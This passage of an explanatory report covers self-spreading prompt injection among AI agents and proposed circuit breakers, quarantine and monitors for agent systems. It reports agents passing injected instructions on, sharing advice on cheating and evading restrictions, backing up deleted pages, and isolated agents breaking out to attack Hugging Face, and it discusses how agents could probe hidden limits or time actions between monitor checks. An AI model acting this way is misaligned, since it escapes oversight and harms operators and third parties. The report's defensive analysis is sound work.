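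Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain as well. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the ideology, was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 to instructions to take a particular action, so resistance to one kind of content does not guarantee resistance to another. Some messages also changed as agents reworded them. The ideology faded over several steps, but the agents kept passing something on.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026.

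### Fewer readers, different models and quarantine

An operator can lower *R* through either factor. Starting from ten readers and a 15% chance of infection, three measures would each bring it below 1:

| Measure | Average readers | Chance per reader | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Limit each agent to six readers | 6 | 15% | 0.9 |
| Give half of the readers a model with a 1% chance | 10 | 8% | 0.8 |
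| Quarantine half of the infected agents before they write anything | 5 | 15% | 0.75 |

The limit has to apply to all of an agent's messages combined. If it applied to each message separately, an infected agent could reach ten readers with two messages, just as a spoofer can split a large order into small ones.

Using different models helps only if agents on the weaker model often write to agents on the stronger one. If agents on the weaker model mostly write to one another, *R* among them stays close to 1.5. An attacker may also find an instruction that works on both models. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed most of their action instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that these instructions usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too.

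Quarantine, which cuts an infected agent off from the others, depends on speed. The model in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the rate at which an agent infects others with the rate at which agents recover or their operators isolate them. If an agent infects three others an hour and its operator isolates it after an average of 15 minutes, it infects an average of 0.75 others. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) derives a similar condition for agents that chat in pairs. The infection grows if the chance that a clean agent catches it from an infected one is more than twice the chance that an infected agent recovers.

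Researchers have mostly modelled quarantine rather than tested it. Isolating an agent and clearing its memory may not be enough, because the next infected file can infect it again, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns. The quarantine would have to cover the files too.

An attacker could also turn quarantine against an honest agent. In another Microsoft Research test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented further evidence. The platform already restricted some tools for agents with low reputation scores. If it also quarantined agents over complaints from other agents, a campaign like this could cause the equivalent of a false halt.

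### What the tested defences achieved and cost

The defence that needed the fewest resources was a paragraph in the agent's start-up file warning about self-spreading ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that it made agents almost completely immune, even to instructions they had developed specifically to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the instruction. The warning takes up little space, but it might also make a cautious agent refuse legitimate requests to pass something on.

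Ordinary work slowed the spread as well. Infected agents with a coding task often got distracted and forgot to mention the instruction.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a check that flags new memories containing instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An assistant that lost one in six of its user's standing instructions would be annoying to work with. However, the harmless examples were all worded like instructions, so the false positive rate for ordinary memories should be lower.

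Wang and Saxena report that Cohen and co-authors' filter for self-copying text caught every attack in their evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, an assistant that handles 200 emails a day would raise three false alarms. Lee and Tiwari reduced infections by labelling messages that came from other agents. Microsoft Research's limits on actions stopped the circulating message, but only after it had used up tool budgets that the agents might have needed for other tasks.

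These results may not hold against an attacker who studies the defence. Wang and Saxena cite research in which adapted attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injection may never be eliminated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. But a defence can stop an outbreak without being perfect. If each infected agent has ten readers, the defence only has to keep each reader's chance of infection below 10%.

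### Outbreaks outside the laboratory

Attackers have tried prompt injection on real agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with planted instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas there and found several attempts, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also built their own version of the site, where their usual methods failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction.

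*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports confirmed incidents involving malicious instructions hidden in the documentation of "skills", add-ons that agents download from marketplaces. These incidents are strong evidence that prompt injection is more than a theoretical risk, but an agent that downloads such a skill does not necessarily pass the instructions on to other agents.

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its automated attack-testing system had found self-copying instructions, which agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools and plans to train future models to resist these instructions.

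The closest thing to a real outbreak happened on a public German-language wiki for programmers. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which it attributes to OpenAI. The agents exchanged advice on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their actions. When administrators began deleting the pages in June, agents made backup copies. Although harmful advice passed between agents, nobody appears to have planted an instruction that copied itself.

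A small outbreak could also go unnoticed. Microsoft Research found that when information passes through a chain of agents, its source is hard to trace from any one agent's point of view.

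## Proposals for circuit breakers on AI agents

Proposals since 2025 apply circuit breakers, kill switches and delays from financial markets to AI agents outside finance. Automatic limits on particular actions transfer best, while a general halt transfers worst because AI agents often have no common price to watch, no single exchange to close and no harmless state to stop in.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that agents that adapt to one another can create dangerous feedback loops. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes a closed digital market for AI agents, with circuit breakers at several levels. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, adds compulsory delays before transactions take effect. Breeden (2026) asks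 in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, whether financial markets need new guardrails against faulty AI models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calculates when an automatic control can stop a misbehaving agent in time.

The table compares how each describes its breakers.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who may stop what | State of the agents | Restart |
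|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Volatility, transactions between agents, hoarding of resources, creation of new tools; thresholds left open | An automatic system raises fees, slows some agents or pauses all non-essential activity | Essential activity continues; the rest left open | Once the anomaly is classified and, if necessary, contained; no time limit |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Agents switching suppliers together, use of shared resources, matching price moves; thresholds left open | A shared marketplace delays, slows or suspends agents; on the open internet, nobody can stop them all | Delayed deals wait; half-finished work left open | Left open |
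| Breeden | Left open | A limit or stop on trading across the market; who decides left open | Left open | Left open |
| Nagaraj and Lee | The estimated chance that an agent is misbehaving | An automatic controller acts on one agent; who runs it left open | Slowed, reset to an earlier state or halted | The agent runs freely while the estimate is below a threshold; no separate procedure |

Breeden's row is mostly blank because she raised guardrails only as a question to explore in simulations. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are jointly experimenting with simulated markets to learn which design features make AI agents herd.

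### What a breaker could measure

The American market-wide halt depends on a single share index. Agents that book travel, write software and order supplies have no such number in common. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching several signs instead, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. But transactions also rise rapidly when popular concert tickets go on sale, so a breaker that reacted to volume alone would cause false halts.

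Limits can also apply to each agent separately, which requires no common measure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hard limits on how often each agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses its tools, though it says the thresholds are difficult to choose. These limits don't catch harm that many agents cause together while each stays within its own limit. If a shop has 10,000 batteries and 1,000 agents may each order 50, together they can order 50,000, five times the stock. The shop can catch this only by adding up all the orders.

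Adding monitors helps only if they watch the right things. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a monitor that counts a coding agent's destructive operations without recording what they affect. If the agent stops deleting scratch work and starts deleting the main version of the code at the same rate, the count does not change, and more monitors of the same kind would also miss it. Controls can also hide evidence, as Nandi and colleagues noted of order caps, so a monitor should record what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves.

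Monitors that share a data source also tend to make the same mistakes, and like the shared errors of similar trading agents, these do not cancel out. If the correlation between the monitors' errors is 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by just under 50%. An operator would gain more from adding one monitor that uses a different data source.

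### How fast a monitor has to be

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a monitor checks an agent at regular intervals and updates its estimate of the chance that the agent is misbehaving. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, a controller steps in. The average time to detection is

*Δ* × (½ + ln(1/*α*) / *E*),

where *Δ* is the time between checks, *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms and *E* is the amount of evidence each check provides. The ½ is there because misbehaviour starts, on average, halfway between two checks. The other term is the number of checks the monitor needs to become sure enough.

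In the paper's example, a trading agent's leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its own money, starts 2 below its limit and rises by 0.1 a second, so it reaches the limit after 20 seconds. With *α* at 0.001 and *E* at 0.2, the monitor needs about 35 checks.

| Time between checks | Average time to detection | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | Yes |
| 1 second | 35 seconds | No |
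| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | No |

Even one check a second is too slow here. At ten checks a second, the operator could make false alarms a thousand times rarer and still detect the problem in about 7 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and describe fitting the model to real agents as an open problem.

### Irreversible actions and built-in delays

A fast monitor cannot recall a payment that has already gone through. Nagaraj and Lee treat such acts as instantaneous events that happen at an average rate *λ*, so the chance of at least one in a period of length *T* is

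1 − *e*^(−*λT*).

If an agent makes one such mistake every 100 days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 26%. In the model, monitoring does not change this figure. The operator can lower it only by making the act rarer or impossible, for instance by removing the agent's access to payments. Halving the rate reduces the chance to 14%.

The result follows almost directly from an assumption that halting an agent does not change the rate. In practice, a halted agent cannot send payments, so a monitor could prevent the first bad payment if the agent shows signs of trouble beforehand. Monitoring can therefore do more than the model implies, although the conclusion holds for mistakes that come without warning.

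A delay before an irreversible act gives somebody time to stop it. If detection and reaction take about 3.6 seconds on average, a controller can often cancel a payment that is held for ten seconds. A person would need a much longer delay than a program. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because the operator builds it in beforehand.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends clearance periods, during which an agent's owner can cancel a deal. In its example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A stop order can fail in the same way if nothing checks for it just before the agent acts.

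An owner who adds delays when others don't may lose business to faster agents. Tomašev and colleagues raise this problem for safety checks in general, and it is a good reason for a marketplace to impose the same rules on everyone.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes delays to dampen feedback between agents. It describes consumer agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier, which then raises its price, so they switch again. Suppose two energy suppliers share 1,000 customers, and each charges 10 cents a unit plus one cent for every 100 customers it has. Supplier A starts with 600 customers and charges 16 cents, while supplier B has 400 and charges 14. If all of A's customers switch to B, B's price rises to 20 cents and A's falls to 10, so all 1,000 switch to A.

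If every agent has to wait an hour, they all still move together an hour later. If only a tenth of the more expensive supplier's customers may switch each hour, supplier A goes from 600 customers to 540 and then to 486. After that, only about 50 customers move back and forth. Delays therefore help most when they differ between agents, much like the staggered trades in Kohli's simulation.

### Who can stop the agents

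An agent's owner can switch it off, but the agent may already have passed work to others. If a purchasing agent has asked three other agents to place orders, halting it does not stop those orders. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting authorised overseers, and some automatic systems, stop agents. They point out that this requires a reliable record of every task one agent has delegated to another.

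Stopping agents across several companies is harder. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through a shared service, such as a marketplace or a directory of AI models. The operators have no forum for arranging a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after interrupting the others' business. A partial halt can also push activity elsewhere, as happened when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in May 2010.

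Tomašev and colleagues propose a closed market, which would bring back a single venue because every connection to the outside world would pass through a monitored gateway. However, agents are valuable largely because they can act in the outside world, and each connection is also a way for harm to get out. A more modest option is to stop agents at services they cannot easily avoid, such as payment systems, though this would not stop an agent that does damage without spending money.

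Whoever orders a stop also has to know who owns each agent. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent, including those created by other agents, to a legally identified owner.

Noticing a problem can take longer than stopping it, even inside one company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating on 8 July 2026. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 July until many of their runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It cut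 off access on 13 July, after the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems by Dubach's count in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI did not identify the attack on its own systems until 19 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

A breaker on messages between the agents could have had a very low threshold, since the agents were not supposed to message each other. It might have stopped them before they entered Hugging Face, but only if it covered the channel they used, which OpenAI had not intended for messages.

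### Stopping without doing harm

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype involved in the attack. That model was experimental, but people depend on many of the systems that agents run, so stopping an agent can itself cause damage. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of this advisory group ask whether a kill switch aimed at one system could also block payments across the financial system.

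The operator of an agent that controls physical equipment has to decide in advance what the equipment should do when a breaker stops the agent. Suppose an agent has set a power station's output to 500 megawatts, and demand is growing by 10 megawatts a minute. If a breaker freezes that setting for ten minutes, the station ends up 100 megawatts short, and other stations have to make up the difference. In a hospital, halting an agent that adjusts a patient's medication could leave the pump running at the wrong rate or cut off the drug altogether.

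*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a pause that exempts essential activity. This exemption helps unless the essential agents are causing the trouble. A better answer is to have a substitute ready to take over from those agents, such as a nurse, a control-room operator or a simple fixed rule. Breeden similarly asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems in case of cyberattacks.

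Nagaraj and Lee's milder controls can also help, because a slowed agent can keep working and a controller can undo some of an agent's mistakes by returning it to an earlier state. But resetting an agent cannot undo a dose that a patient has already received, and slowing down an agent that balances a power grid may be as bad as stopping it. Any agent that controls equipment therefore needs its own rule for stopping.

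### Starting again

US stock trading resumes 15 minutes after the first market-wide halt. Tomašev and colleagues would instead let agents resume once someone has diagnosed the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This makes a premature restart less likely, but a false halt could last as long as the investigation. They call for procedures for resuming safely after an unnecessary stop, but their sections on breakers and interruption do not describe any.

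Restarting agents after a pause can cause a new overload. Suppose agents normally send a marketplace 1,000 requests a minute, and it can handle 1,500. A 30-minute pause leaves 30,000 requests waiting. If every agent retries at once, the surge may trip the breaker again. If the marketplace instead limits intake to 1,500 requests a minute, clearing the backlog takes an hour, because 1,000 new requests arrive every minute.

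Some waiting requests will be out of date by the time a halt ends, so the agents should check them before acting on them. Stock exchanges deal with a backlog by matching orders in an auction, but travel bookings and software updates have no price at which to match them.

### Agents that see the stop coming

Members of the Bank of England consortium also warned that AI agents may decide too quickly for the usual interventions, including kill switches and circuit breakers. The best response is an automatic limit outside the model, like the freeze that prevented most of the fall in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Members thought preset breakers might suit some of the riskier uses. Some doubted that AI-driven markets pose risks that older trading programs don't, though members also noted that AI is less predictable and can operate on a larger scale.

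Agents that expect a stop may rush to act before it comes, as traders may before a market halt (the magnet effect). *Distributional AGI Safety* and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* both recommend hiding details of the monitoring from the agents. An agent could still find a hidden limit by trial and error. If the limit is between 1 and 1,024 requests a minute, ten trials are enough, because each can rule out half the remaining values. About half the trials would trip the limit, so an operator who reviews every stop should notice the pattern and could then change the limit.

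Secrecy also keeps the owner of an honest agent from planning for a limit the way investors, who know the American thresholds, can plan for a halt. Outsiders cannot judge whether a hidden limit is sensible.

Unpredictable timing is easier to justify. Suppose five monitors each check an agent every ten seconds. If they all check at the same moment, the agent goes unobserved for ten seconds at a time. Spacing the checks evenly shortens the gap to two seconds, but an agent that learns the schedule can still act between checks. Nagaraj and Lee recommend dividing the time into equal slots, here two seconds each, and checking at a random moment in each slot. The gap is then never longer than four seconds, and the agent cannot tell when the next check will come.

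### Attackers that trigger the stop

An attacker could also use a breaker to shut down a service. Suppose a marketplace normally receives 10,000 requests a minute and pauses at 50,000. An attacker could then trigger the pause by sending 40,000 extra requests in a minute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small charges on interactions between agents, but at a tenth of a cent per request, the attack would cost only $40.

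A limit on each owner works better than a limit on each agent, because one person can run many agents. If no owner may send more than 100 requests a minute, an attacker needs 400 verified owners to send 40,000. Tiers also help, since a breaker that slows the heaviest users first will affect the attacker's agents before most others.

An attacker who controls a monitor may be able to manipulate a circuit breaker without sending any requests. Suppose five monitors each estimate the chance that an agent is misbehaving, and a controller halts the agent if the average exceeds 25%. If four honest monitors report 10% and a compromised one reports 100%, the average is 28%, so the controller halts a well-behaved agent. A compromised monitor can also keep a misbehaving agent running. If the honest monitors report 30% and the compromised one reports zero, the average is 24%, so the controller doesn't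 halt the agent.

Using the median instead of the average gives the right answer in both cases, and works as long as attackers control fewer than half of the monitors. But it uses the honest monitors' evidence less efficiently. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that, as a result, detection takes about 57% longer when there are many monitors. In their trading example, the delay would rise from 3.5 to about 5.5 seconds, still well within the 20 seconds available.
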